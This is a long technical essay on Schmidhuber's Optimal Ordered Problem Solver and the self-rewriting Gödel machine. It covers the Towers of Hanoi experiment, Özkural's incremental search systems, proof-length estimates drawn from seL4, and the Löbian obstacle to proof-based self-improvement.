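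The beginning of a program, once run, can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow. In the language Schmidhuber used for his experiments, each instruction has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The instruction boostq(m) raises the weight of every instruction that occurs in the m-th frozen program. OOPS searches the continuations of a beginning with the weights it has set, and restores the old weights when it moves on to a different beginning. A harmful change therefore wastes only the time allotted to programs that share the beginning that made it. Schmidhuber calls this *metasearching*, since OOPS is searching for better ways to search.

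### Where the factor of 8 comes from

Suppose that a program p with probability P solves the current set of tasks in k steps. A perfectly bias-optimal searcher would find it within k/P steps. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS needs at most 8k/P, and each of three causes contributes a factor of 2:

- OOPS gives half its time to extensions of the latest program and half to fresh programs, and p belongs to only one of these groups.
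- OOPS does not know the necessary time limit in advance, so it repeats the search with limits that double.
- Restoring the storage after a test can take as long as the test itself.

If k is 1,000 and P is one in a billion, the ideal searcher needs 10¹² steps and OOPS needs at most 8 × 10¹² by Schmidhuber's count. As with Levin search, he counts only one factor of 2 for the doubling, so the strict worst case is 16k/P. Measuring time and switching between tasks slow the search further, and he expects OOPS to be slower by a total factor of less than 100 on ordinary computers.

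P in this formula is the probability of p given everything that OOPS has frozen so far. If the frozen programs are useless for a new task, P is no higher than it would be in plain Levin search, and OOPS slows by up to another factor of 2 because it also tries to extend the latest program. The guarantee limits the slowdown from irrelevant experience but does not ensure that earlier solutions will help with new tasks.

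### Thirty disks

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with n disks of different sizes stacked on the first of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,073,741,823 for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves becomes infeasible as n grows, but a short recursive program generates the solution for any n. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it.

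The programming language was modelled on Forth, in which instructions take their arguments from a stack. It had 68 general instructions for arithmetic, copying, function calls and changing probabilities. Schmidhuber added three for the puzzle, one to move a disk and two to swap the roles of pegs. He also supplied the number of disks and a symbol for each peg as inputs, which he calls substantial prior knowledge. Even so, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

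He therefore gave it 30 easier tasks first. In the n-th task, a program had to write k ones followed by k twos, such as 111222 for k = 3, for every k from 1 to n. These tasks required two more instructions, for a total of 73. The Hanoi tasks followed, again with n from 1 to 30. OOPS ran on a 1.5 GHz computer at one to two million steps a second.

| Task solved | Total steps so far | Time so far |
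|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, n = 1 | 480,000 | under a second |
| n = 3 | 10⁸ | about a minute |
| n = 5 | 3 × 10⁹ | about an hour |
| n = 6 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 0.3 days |
| n = 7 to 30 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 20 milliseconds more |
| Hanoi, 2 disks | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | over a day |
| 3 disks | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | about 3 days |
| 4 to 30 disks | 6.8 × 10¹¹ | about 4 days |

For n = 2 to 5 in the first sequence, OOPS kept extending its program for n = 1, which grew long and clumsy. At n = 6 it found a new, recursive program of five instructions that worked for every n. Likewise, at three disks it found a new program of ten instructions that solved the puzzle for any number of disks. For the remaining 27 Hanoi tasks, OOPS only had to run this program, without further search. The run for 30 disks took 33 billion steps, about 5% of the total.

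Over the four days, OOPS tested about 94 billion program beginnings, averaging seven steps each. Schmidhuber cites earlier learning systems that had managed three and five disks, and a planning researcher's estimate that planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks. Those planners knew only the puzzle's moves and searched for a sequence of them, whereas OOPS searched for a program. The comparison therefore mainly shows the advantage of searching among programs when a short one exists.

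### The thousandfold acceleration

The Hanoi program begins with three instructions unrelated to disks. They put the number 3 on the stack, subtract 1, and call boostq with the result, 2. This call makes the five instructions of the second frozen program, the recursive solver for ones and twos, more probable in the rest of the program. Three of the five, which begin a function, make it call itself, and end it, also occur in the Hanoi solver.

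OOPS computed 2 by subtracting 1 from 3 because, before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber had raised the weights of six instructions, including the ones that produce 3 and subtract 1, but not the one that produces 2. By his formula, the longer route was about ten times more probable than the direct one.

The following table gives the probability of the Hanoi solver under different conditions, from his calculations.

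| Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|
| 73 equally likely instructions | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Weights raised by hand | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Weights raised by hand and then by boostq | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Only seven instructions, equally likely | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Using the frozen program made the solver roughly 1,000 times more probable than in a language with equal weights, and 2,000 times more probable than with the hand-set weights alone. Schmidhuber estimates the speedup at "a factor of 1000 or so", which would mean days of search instead of several years. He calculated this from the probabilities and did not run the search for several years without the easier tasks.

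The last row shows how much depends on the programming language. With hindsight, a designer could remove nearly all the instructions that the solver does not use. The solver would then be about 13,000 times more probable than it was after training, and Schmidhuber estimates that OOPS could solve the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without first training on easier tasks. The three recursion instructions also helped, because Schmidhuber had composed them by hand from simpler ones. The instruction that begins a function even included the test for stopping the recursion.

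He had also raised the weight of boostq to express a belief that previously useful instructions would be useful again. Without this increase, the same formula gives a trained probability about 25 times lower.

The order of the tasks mattered just as much. Schmidhuber chose the task of writing ones and twos to teach OOPS about recursion, and it prepares OOPS well for the puzzle because both have short recursive solutions. Within the first sequence, the programs for n = 1 to 5 did not help OOPS find the general program at n = 6. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a badly chosen sequence can take longer than the final task alone, and that OOPS does not invent easier tasks. The experiment shows that reuse can work, but one favourable sequence is not enough to estimate how often it will.

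### The second target theorem and the first

The many target theorems a Gödel machine may have to prove in its lifetime also form a sequence of tasks. Schmidhuber describes how BIOPS could use OOPS from the second theorem onwards. This works only if the first rewrite left the proof searcher unchanged and returned control to it. The searcher then freezes the proof technique that reached the first target theorem. The next search spends half its time on techniques that begin with the frozen one and half on new techniques, which may call it or edit a copy of it. The factor of 8 still applies.

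Reusing an earlier solution could greatly shorten the search. Suppose the second target theorem requires a technique of 12 instructions that runs for a million steps. In a language of 64 instructions, BIOPS alone might need 600 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the first eight instructions are the frozen technique, OOPS only has to find the other four. The bound 8k/P is then 1.3 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about a tenth of a millisecond at the same speed.

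Schmidhuber gives no example of two target theorems whose proofs overlap to this extent. A loop that derives what the hardware will do should remain useful after a rewrite, since the hardware axioms stay the same, but an argument about the old solver may stop being useful because the rewrite has replaced the code it refers to. If the rewrite also replaces the proof searcher, the frozen technique won't help unless the new searcher keeps it.

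None of this shortens the search for the first target theorem, because BIOPS has nothing to reuse until it has proved one. In the Hanoi experiment, the solver had already found a recursive program on easier tasks before the difficult search began, but the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber describes it has no easier proof tasks before its first rewrite. A designer could train the searcher on simple theorems beforehand and store the techniques that prove them, but would have to choose theorems whose proofs resemble the proof that a rewrite is useful.

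### Solomonoff's proposals and Özkural's measurements

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, had proposed incremental versions of Levin search in the 1980s and continued to develop them after 2000. He called a solution's running time divided by its probability, t/P, the *conceptual jump size*. After each task, his machine would raise the probabilities of programs resembling earlier solutions. A teacher would order the tasks so that each jump size was small enough for the search to find a solution.

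How much time this can save depends on how much the solutions have in common. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, measures the length of a solution with probability P as −log₂ P bits. The paper shows that if two solutions share m bits, the second search can become at most 2^m times faster. For example, if two 30-bit solutions share ten bits, the second search is at most 1,024 times faster. The actual speedup is smaller, because looking up the first solution and updating the probabilities also take time.

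Eray Özkural, a computer scientist at Bilkent University in Ankara, built systems to test these ideas. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes one that runs on desktop computers and searches for programs in the language Scheme. The system generates programs from a grammar in which every rule has a probability. After finding each solution, it raises the probabilities of the rules that the solution used and stores the solution so that later programs can call it.

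Reuse worked as intended on simple tasks. *Gigamachine* needed 25,806 trials to find a program that squares a number, then 25,056 to find one that computes the fourth power by squaring twice. The logical function nand (true unless both inputs are true) took 8.4 million trials, and the related function nor, which came next, took 428,000. These figures compare different tasks, so they don't separate the effect of learning from differences in difficulty. The factorial function was too hard, and Özkural stopped the search after more than a day on its fifth example, 4! = 24.

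*Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (Özkural, 2011) reports a more direct test, which ran the successor on the same tasks with and without updates, using 144 processor cores. Six tasks took 7,150 seconds without updates and 245 with them, a 29-fold speedup. The search for the fourth power became 272 times faster, and the search for the logical function xor, which followed nand, fell from 1,849 seconds to 4. A shorter sequence of three tasks sped up by less than a factor of 2.

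Even with updates, nand took 210 of the 245 seconds. It was the first of the two logical functions, so the system had no similar solution to build on. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty, on a much larger scale, before it proves its first target theorem. In the paper on *Gigamachine*, Özkural judged that his system had little chance of rewriting itself without further development.

His method also lacks a guarantee that OOPS has. The system keeps its changed probabilities for all later tasks, so raising some of them makes other programs permanently less likely, as in Adaptive Levin Search. Özkural replies that Levin search with the new probabilities still has an optimal order of running time. This is true as long as the grammar can still generate every program, but the constant factor may rise for an unrelated task.

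### Physical limits

Reuse can make it feasible to find a long solution if each step towards it adds only a little new code. Schmidhuber estimates how large a single step could ever be. He cites a physical limit of at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A computer with the mass of the sun could perform 2 × 10⁸¹. He calculates that the sun-mass computer might find, within a minute, a program that requires 200 new bits and runs for 10²⁰ steps.

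With 300 new bits, the search would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as with 200, which is more than 10²² years by the bound 8k/P. Schmidhuber concludes that OOPS will fail on such problems for centuries, because the speed of light limits how fast the computer could gain mass. In a language of 64 equally likely instructions, 200 bits correspond to 33 instructions and 300 bits to 50.

Heat would become a problem long before this limit, because densely packed computers warm up when they erase information. Schmidhuber notes that OOPS would suit reversible hardware, which avoids erasing information, because OOPS already undoes every change that a tested program makes.

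In 2004 he expected computers to become a billion times faster in 30 years. OOPS could then learn the 20-disk puzzle from scratch in about a day, without easier tasks or raised weights. In a language of 64 instructions, however, a billionfold speedup lets a search find programs only five instructions longer in the same time.

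## What a proof of a useful rewrite must establish

The length of the search depends on the number of instructions in the shortest suitable proof technique, which depends on what the technique must prove. Although the target theorem fits on one line, its two sides cover everything that can happen to the machine after t₁. A technique must derive from the axioms what switchprog will do on the given hardware and how the environment will respond, then show that the result is worth more than anything the present code would achieve, including through later rewrites.

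### From the axioms to the inequality

Switchprog is only a string of bits, and its effects follow from the hardware axioms. In Schmidhuber's example of such an axiom, for a 64-bit machine, the instruction pointer rises by 1 at each step unless it has reached its maximum or a certain bit signals a jump. A real processor needs similar axioms for all its instructions. The proof applies them one after another, or uses a general argument about a loop, to derive what storage will contain once switchprog has run. The derivation starts from the contents of storage at t₁, which is still in the future, so the proof must also establish what the solver and the searcher will have written by then, or show that this makes no difference.

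The environment axioms may leave open which of many probability distributions is the true one, in which case the proof has to hold for all of them. For example, one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems states that if certain bits of storage and input have given values, then at some point in the next 15,597 steps a particular six-bit input will arrive with a probability above 99.8%, whichever of the allowed distributions is true. Axioms that allow more distributions are less likely to be wrong, but less can be proved from them. If the rewrite helps under one allowed distribution and hurts under another, no proof can show that it is useful under both. A designer can avoid this problem by also assigning each distribution a probability, so that the proof only has to show that the rewrite is useful on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats such a prior as a necessary assumption for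 every proof-based agent.

The comparison with the present code is usually the hardest part. One approach is to prove a lower bound on the reward from switching that exceeds an upper bound on the reward from continuing. But the present code would keep searching if it continued, and nobody knows what it would find. The axioms may limit the reward per step. Suppose that limit is 10 units, the present solver earns 1 unit per step, and a million steps remain. The limit alone allows continuing to bring up to 10 million units, so this approach can't prove that a switchprog earning 2 units per step, or 2 million in total, is useful. The proof would instead have to show that the new code can still make every improvement the old code would have made.

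The proof must also rule out harm from the later rewrites that switchprog leads to. Switchprog may replace the utility function, but the proof has to use the present one, so a new function that assigns huge rewards for nothing can't justify the switch. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the Gödel machine to a different kind of self-improving program and keeps the axioms and the utility function as read-only data supplied from outside.

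### Correct and faster programs

A proof that a new program is correct and faster does not show that it is worth switching to. Proving correctness shows that the program's output matches a specification for every permitted input, and proving that it is faster only compares two running times. Suppose a correct new control program for a robot calculates each command in 500 steps instead of 1,000, but the motors accept a command only every 10,000 steps. The robot behaves exactly as before, so the rewrite gains nothing unless something else can use the 500 saved steps.

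An incorrect program can also be a useful rewrite. A route planner that fails on one map in a thousand but is a hundred times faster may well raise the expected reward. To prove this, the machine needs axioms about how often such maps occur and how much reward each failure loses.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the Gödel machine as an ordinary utility-maximising agent, except that it "requires proof instead of mere calculation". An ordinary agent could estimate the route planner's value by trying it on a sample of maps. The Gödel machine can use the same observations only if its axioms allow it to derive the inequality from them.

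### Pressing a lever

One of Schmidhuber's easy cases is the lever example, in which the machine interrupts AIXI(t,l)'s set-up phase to start pressing. Suppose that each press takes ten steps and pays one unit, and that a million steps remain at t₁. A proof that switching to a lever-pressing loop is useful could go as follows:

1. By the hardware axioms, the loop presses the lever every ten steps, so it earns 100,000 units.
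2. By the environment and reward axioms, nothing else pays, and no program can press more often. No program can therefore earn more than 100,000 units.
3. By the hardware axioms, the present code won't press the lever in the first ten steps after t₁. It can therefore earn at most 99,999 units, even if it finds the same loop immediately afterwards.

The limit in line 2 applies to every program, so the proof doesn't depend on what the searcher would find. The last line shows that switching now is strictly better than switching later.

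A commenter in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* agrees that the proof search would end in such simple cases. The machine would then jump to the best strategy without improving its proof checker. The search could also end in more complicated cases, where the best strategy may be uncomputable or its optimality unprovable. The commenter sees no reason why it should, but the target theorem doesn't require the best possible strategy, and a small improvement that leaves the searcher running can be better than waiting. A simple limit on the reward is then no longer enough for the proof, which has to deal with the search itself.

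### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

Schmidhuber's other easy case is a rewrite of this kind. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a proof searcher subroutine is worth the time the change takes, because that time is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. The proof only needs to show which option is better, not by how much. This part of the argument is indeed easy, since a change that takes 10,000 steps and saves 500 per call makes up for those steps after 20 calls.

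Schmidhuber doesn't spell out the rest of the proof. Take the routine that restores storage after BIOPS has tested a technique. A proof that a faster version is useful would need at least these facts:

1. In every situation in which the searcher calls it, the new routine restores exactly the same bits as the old one.
2. On this processor, it takes half as many steps.
3. It changes nothing else, and doesn't occupy storage that the solver or the techniques need.
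4. Switchprog overwrites only the old routine, resets the switchbit and returns control to the right place in the searcher.
5. No other code jumps into the middle of the old routine, reads its bits as data or relies on how long it takes.
6. The new timing of the search does no harm.
7. The saved steps bring some reward.

A programmer might take most of these facts for granted. The first five concern only code and hardware, and in a small, well-organised program they may have short proofs. The fifth can take more work, because it concerns all the code in storage.

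The rewrite also changes when techniques start, so they may read different values from the clock and the inputs. A technique that would have run when the robot's tank was full may now run when it is half empty, and its proof would then fail. The faster machine may therefore act differently from the old one, rather than just sooner. The designer could pad the new routine with idle steps to keep the old timing, but this would also remove the gain in speed.

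If the saved steps go to further proof search, they bring reward only if that search finds something useful, which is hard to prove in advance. The relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, avoids this requirement but still needs a proof that the faster search does no harm. The proof may be easier if the saved steps go to the solver instead. Suppose the searcher has 10% of the processor's time and spends half of that restoring storage. Halving the restoring time frees 2.5% of all steps, raising the solver's share from 90% to 92.5%. If the axioms imply that the solver earns one unit of reward per step, the value of the saved time follows directly. The searcher also still tests techniques at about the same rate, so their timing changes less than if it had kept the saved steps.

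Schmidhuber's claim is therefore plausible for a machine whose designer planned for such proofs. It doesn't follow from the factor of two alone.

### How long proofs about real software are

The best-known measure of proof length for real software comes from seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the project, gives these figures:

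| Part of the project | Size |
|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code |
| C code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages |
| Total work, including design and new tools | about 25 person-years |

This comes to about 27 lines of proof per line of verified C. For comparison, the group puts the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, which says four colours are enough for any map, at about 60,000 lines. People wrote the seL4 proof, and a computer checked it. The person-years figure is now mainly of historical interest because trained models can also write long formal proofs.

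At the same ratio, a rewrite of 20 lines would need a proof of more than 500 lines. The first rewrite could need a much longer proof. According to a summary by Lin, one main part of the seL4 proof connects the code with its specification, and 80% of the effort in that part went into invariants, which are properties that every operation of the kernel must preserve. Even a small change can affect an invariant of the whole system, so the prover needs the invariants before it can show that the change is harmless.

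Later changes can reuse much of this work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they kept the proof up to date while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed over almost a decade. A self-rewriting program could likewise keep its theorems about code that a rewrite does not change.

The seL4 proof also covers less than a target theorem, because it concerns the kernel's correctness and not whether one version earns more reward than another. A presentation by NICTA (2014), the research centre that then housed the project, lists the analysis of running times as a separate result. Lin notes that the original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The developers later extended the proof to the compiled program. A Gödel machine's designer can add similar assumptions as axioms, but if one of them is false, the machine may prove that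 a harmful rewrite is useful.

These figures don't set a minimum length for proofs about a Gödel machine. Somebody might find a shorter proof for seL4, and a designer could choose a program much simpler than a kernel. The number of lines also differs from the number of inferences, because one line can start an automatic procedure that performs many. The designer of a Gödel machine could supply such procedures as instructions that proof techniques can use.

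But the figures suggest that the first useful proof is far beyond the reach of BIOPS without such help. With 64 equally likely instructions, even a technique of 20 instructions is too long to find, and a hand-written proof of 500 lines would need far more instructions, unless a short program could generate most of it. The seL4 team also knew which program to verify, whereas the machine has to find both the rewrite and its proof.

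### Rewrites that have no proof

Faster computers and better searches make long proofs easier to find, but some useful rewrites have no proof at all. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Let G be such a statement. Suppose the present code can never earn more than one unit of reward per step, and the axioms imply that switchprog earns two if G is true and none if it is false. The rewrite would double the reward, but proving this would require proving G, which is impossible from the axioms. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any target theorem, even with unlimited computing time.

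Most practical cases are less clear. A contributor to *AI reflection problem* gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method that nobody has proved unbreakable. A Gödel machine that needed a proof of security could not use RSA, although people have used it for decades. Such a proof might exist, or RSA might be breakable. An axiom estimating the risk could be enough to let the machine use RSA, but the designer would have to supply the estimate.

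By *Rice's theorem* (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it. One such property is giving the output 1 for at least one input. No algorithm can therefore correctly sort all possible rewrites into useful and useless ones when usefulness depends on what they compute for infinitely many inputs.

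Schmidhuber replies that these infinite sets of inputs are irrelevant to a machine that will experience only a limited number of events in its life. This is a good answer, and the machine also needs only a proof about one switchprog, not a method that works for every program. If the environment is fully predictable, the machine could in principle simulate both versions to the end of its life and compare the rewards.

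That makes the question decidable, but answering it can take a lot of computation. Unless there is a shortcut, fully simulating the next 10¹⁵ steps takes at least 10¹⁵ steps, so the machine's lifetime would end before the simulation gave an answer. If the machine also receives one unpredictable bit every second, there are 2^86,400 possible input sequences for a single day, a number with about 26,000 digits, so the proof needs a general argument that covers them all at once.

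### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A different problem arises when the rewritten machine will also act on proofs. Ideally, the present machine would prove before switching that its successor will make only good changes. The obvious way is to prove that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. But if the successor uses the same axioms, the present machine can't in general prove the second claim. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the *Löbian obstacle*.

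To see why, apply the principle "whatever these axioms prove is true" to the statement 0 = 1. This gives "if the axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the axioms never prove it, so they are consistent. As with HSEARCH, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of this from the axioms themselves unless they are inconsistent. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is more general. If a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ, it also proves φ. A system that proved this implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

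Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the obstacle in a simple model. Their agent has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only if it has a proof that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The suggestion might be to become a new agent of the same type, whose default is at least as good as the old agent's. The new agent would either take its default action or do something it has proved to be at least as good. This change looks obviously safe, but the old agent can't prove that it is unless it can trust the new agent's proofs.

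Simply adding the trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the bad decisions that follow with what they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed at some point but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have proved by then that more waiting is fine. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button. A known last step T would remove this version of the paradox, because at step T the agent can't rely on a later step.

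The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. For example, it can start with seven added layers of axioms, each stating that the layers below prove only truths, and give up one layer with each rewrite. After seven rewrites, none are left. Fallenstein found a better arrangement, an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next proves only truths within a limited class of statements. This class includes statements that a checkable condition holds at every time step, such as "up to time t, the agent has not destroyed the world". An agent that can express its goals in this form could justify any number of rewrites.

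### How far the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines have the same problem, and describe a second one. By default, a Gödel machine continues as it is, which includes searching for more proofs. Since the machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, it can't rule out that this search will find a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine might then "prove" that a rewrite is useful and adopt it, and that rewrite might happen to be excellent. They argue that the machine therefore can't prove that any action is strictly better than continuing.

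This argument doesn't apply to the lever example. Even a machine that found the best possible program by chance couldn't earn more than 99,999 units if it started ten steps late. The proof relies on a limit that holds for all programs, so it doesn't matter whether the searcher's axioms are consistent. The objection is much stronger where no such limit is available.

The faster subroutine is one of those cases. If the new searcher uses the same axioms and rules as the old one, the machine may be able to prove, without trusting the axioms, that both can prove exactly the same statements. *AI reflection problem* includes the point that comparing the new design directly with the old one avoids some of the difficulties in this way. But finding the same rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and to show that, the machine would again have to trust its future proofs. Giving the saved steps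 to the solver avoids part of this problem, though the proof must still show that the small changes in timing do no harm.

A limited lifetime also helps in principle. The searcher can complete only a finite number of proofs before step T, and the axioms are enough to settle questions about a finite number of proofs, if necessary by checking each one. The remaining obstacle is time, because without a shortcut, checking every proof the future searcher might produce would take at least as long as the search itself.

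Reasoning with probabilities may be another way to avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They sketch conditions under which such an agent has no reason to modify itself. They assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behavior, not on how it thinks. They also exclude cases in which the agent's separate decisions fail to fit together, an assumption they say their proof relies on too heavily. These results don't directly apply to a Gödel machine, which works with expected values but derives them by ordinary proofs. The assumption about outward behavior also leaves out the computing resources an agent uses, and saving these is a main reason for a Gödel machine to rewrite itself.

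### Schmidhuber's reply

Schmidhuber doesn't regard undecidability as a problem for the design. The machine ignores any improvement it can't prove useful and keeps its present code. He adds that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

The first part of the reply is correct. An unprovable improvement doesn't make the machine malfunction, and the global optimality theorem still holds for the rewrites the machine can prove useful. But the theorem doesn't establish how many such rewrites there are. If the machine has to ignore nearly all useful changes, it will perform much like its initial solver, except that it also loses time to proof search.

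The comparison with humans is right about proof. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Aaronson likewise rejects the idea that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people, on the grounds that human mathematicians aren't absolutely certain either. He is about 98% confident that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution.

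People also act on this kind of confidence. A programmer can install a faster subroutine after testing it on a thousand cases, and can trust a colleague's reasoning without a proof that the axioms of mathematics are consistent. A Gödel machine can do the same only if its axioms let it prove from the test results that the change would increase expected utility. People face the same limits on what can be proved, but they can also make improvements that they can't prove are improvements.

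## Whether the constant factors can be reduced

A Gödel machine that can prove only a few rewrites might still do well if one of them made all later proofs much easier to find. Schmidhuber argues that such a rewrite could drastically shrink the slowdown factors, typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that Levin search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) cannot reduce because their search procedures are fixed. His example of a speed-up is a subroutine that runs twice as fast.

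### Faster code or a better bias

A rewrite can speed up the searcher's code or change the bias so that the right proof technique gets a larger share of the time. For a technique of 20 instructions in a language of 64, almost all of the search time comes from the factor 1/P(w) = 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. Faster code doesn't change this factor. For example, even if undoing a technique's changes took no time, BIOPS would be at most about twice as fast.

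Large savings therefore require a better bias. A change of bias is easiest to justify if it only excludes techniques that cannot succeed. For example, a technique that enters an endless loop before calling check() uses all the time allotted to it in every phase. If the machine proves that all techniques with a certain beginning do this, it can drop them and give their time to the others. Dropping techniques that hold half of the total probability doubles the probability of the rest. To make the remaining techniques 10¹⁸ times more probable, the machine would have to prove that techniques holding all but one part in 10¹⁸ of the probability are useless.

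The Gödel machine could also spend more of its search time on proof techniques that look promising. It would then need to prove that these techniques are likely to work on future target theorems, whose proofs it has not yet found. The axioms can support such a proof only if they contain information about future tasks, which the designer would have to supply.

### The price of the first rewrite

The original searcher has to find the first proof before any such saving is possible. Suppose that this takes a technique of eight instructions, for which the bound was 1.1 × 10²¹ steps, and that the rewrite makes the search a million times faster. If the next rewrite needs ten instructions, the bound for finding it falls from 4.6 × 10²⁴ steps to 4.6 × 10¹⁸. But the two searches together still take up to 1.1 × 10²¹ steps, nearly all of them for the first. If the first proof needs 20 instructions, the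 machine never gets far enough to speed up its search.

The objection follows from Schmidhuber's own requirement that the lifetime be long enough to absorb the initial search. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that for many everyday problems "we cannot ignore this constant overhead". He gave this as his reason for also working on recurrent neural networks (networks that feed some of their results back in as inputs), which have no proof of optimality but are much more practical for small problems.

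The objection also implies that self-rewriting is less of an advantage than it seems. Suppose a machine can rewrite only its solver, and its fixed proof searcher always uses 10% of the processor time. Its first rewrite could install a solver that contains a faster proof searcher. The new solver gets the other 90% of the time, so it takes about 11% longer than it would with the whole processor. A full Gödel machine could remove that slowdown by deleting the old searcher, but like the first machine, it would have to find one proof with the searcher it started with.

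Schmidhuber's criticism is stronger against plain Levin search, which incurs its constant factor again on each new task. It is also partly justified against HSEARCH, which generally can't switch to a program that relies on proofs from the same axioms.

### Theorems added as axioms

Schmidhuber's paper ends with the question of which generally useful theorems the designer should add as axioms to keep a Gödel machine's initial overhead small, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* likewise predicts that practical versions will require "a thoughtful choice of the initial axioms and the initial proof searcher". Neither paper suggests a list of axioms.

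Adding an intermediate result as an axiom can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a 20-instruction technique uses 12 of its instructions to prove that a certain routine always restores storage correctly. If the designer adds this result as an axiom, a two-instruction call to get-axiom can replace those 12. The technique then has ten instructions, and at 10¹⁸ steps a second the bound on the search falls from 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years to 53 days.

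Each added theorem also lengthens the list of axioms, and a technique must specify which axiom to use. Choosing one of 64 equally likely axioms takes 6 bits, while choosing one of about a million takes 20. Every call to get-axiom is then 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times less probable. In a longer proof with five such calls, the loss is a factor of 2⁷⁰, which is more than the 2⁶⁰ gained by leaving out ten instructions. The designer can reduce this loss by making the most useful axioms selectable with fewer bits, but that requires knowing which ones the proof will need.

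The added theorems bring no new risk if the designer has correctly proved them from the original axioms. The machine could also add such theorems itself. Schmidhuber's list of possible rewrites includes replacing or extending the axioms with theorems derived from them, if the machine proves that it should. It would still need the original axioms to prove that the first such change is worthwhile.

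Other useful axioms are assumptions that nobody has derived, such as the assumption that doing the same thing faster raises utility. On a mailing list, Wei Dai argued that a Gödel machine could adopt a faster theorem prover once it had proved that the new prover accepts exactly the same theorems as the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004) that the extra speed need not raise utility. If a machine's solver repeatedly presses a button that gives the machine the equivalent of a nasty electric shock, doubling the solver's speed doubles the number of shocks.

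The designer could add an axiom stating that the present system works well, so that speeding it up is an improvement. Yudkowsky points out that this is good knowledge if the system does work, "but not otherwise". The axiom shortens the proof by leaving out the step that would have revealed the problem with the button.

Yudkowsky also sketched a design with a separate test for changes to the program that verifies proofs. To replace the verifier, the machine would only have to show that the old one would accept every proof the new one accepts, without proving anything about utility. But some parts of the machine, such as the interface between the verifier and everything else, would have to stay fixed, so the machine could no longer rewrite all of its code. He warned that he had not worked the argument out formally and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. Even if the argument is sound,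 a faster verifier would save little time in BIOPS, because checking each line is already quick.

### A bias or a proof supplied by hand

A designer who knows what useful proofs look like can also build this knowledge into the bias. In the earlier example, narrowing each choice from 64 instructions to eight saved as much time as adding the axiom did. Both changes make the right technique 2⁶⁰ times more probable, which means the designer has supplied 60 bits of information about it. Sixty bits take up about as much storage as eight letters of text, but finding the right ones may take years of work.

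At the extreme, the designer writes the whole technique by hand. If the designer gives it a probability of 1/2 and it runs for a million steps, the bound 4t/P is eight million steps, or eight milliseconds at a billion steps a second. The designer also knows the exact contents of storage at step 1, before any inputs have arrived, which is an advantage over the searcher. A hand-written proof can rely on this knowledge if it concerns an early time t₁.

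A designer who already has a useful rewrite and a proof could install the new code from the beginning, but using the machine's own procedure has two advantages. The machine checks every line of the proof, so it rejects the rewrite if the designer has made a mistake, although it can't detect a false axiom. A searcher that uses OOPS can also keep the technique and reuse parts of it for the next target theorem.

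Adding axioms can reduce the constant factor just as much if the designer adds the target theorem itself. A proof technique then only has to copy the rewrite into switchprog, look up the axiom and call check(). The machine would accept the rewrite because of the designer's axiom, and check() would not protect it if that axiom were false.

These remedies move the work to the designer, but they also reduce it, because people do not list proofs blindly. The seL4 team, for example, completed a proof that blind enumeration would never have reached. The designer also does this work before step 1, so it uses none of the machine's lifetime. In the break-even model, C is then close to zero for the first rewrite, so even a small improvement is worth making.

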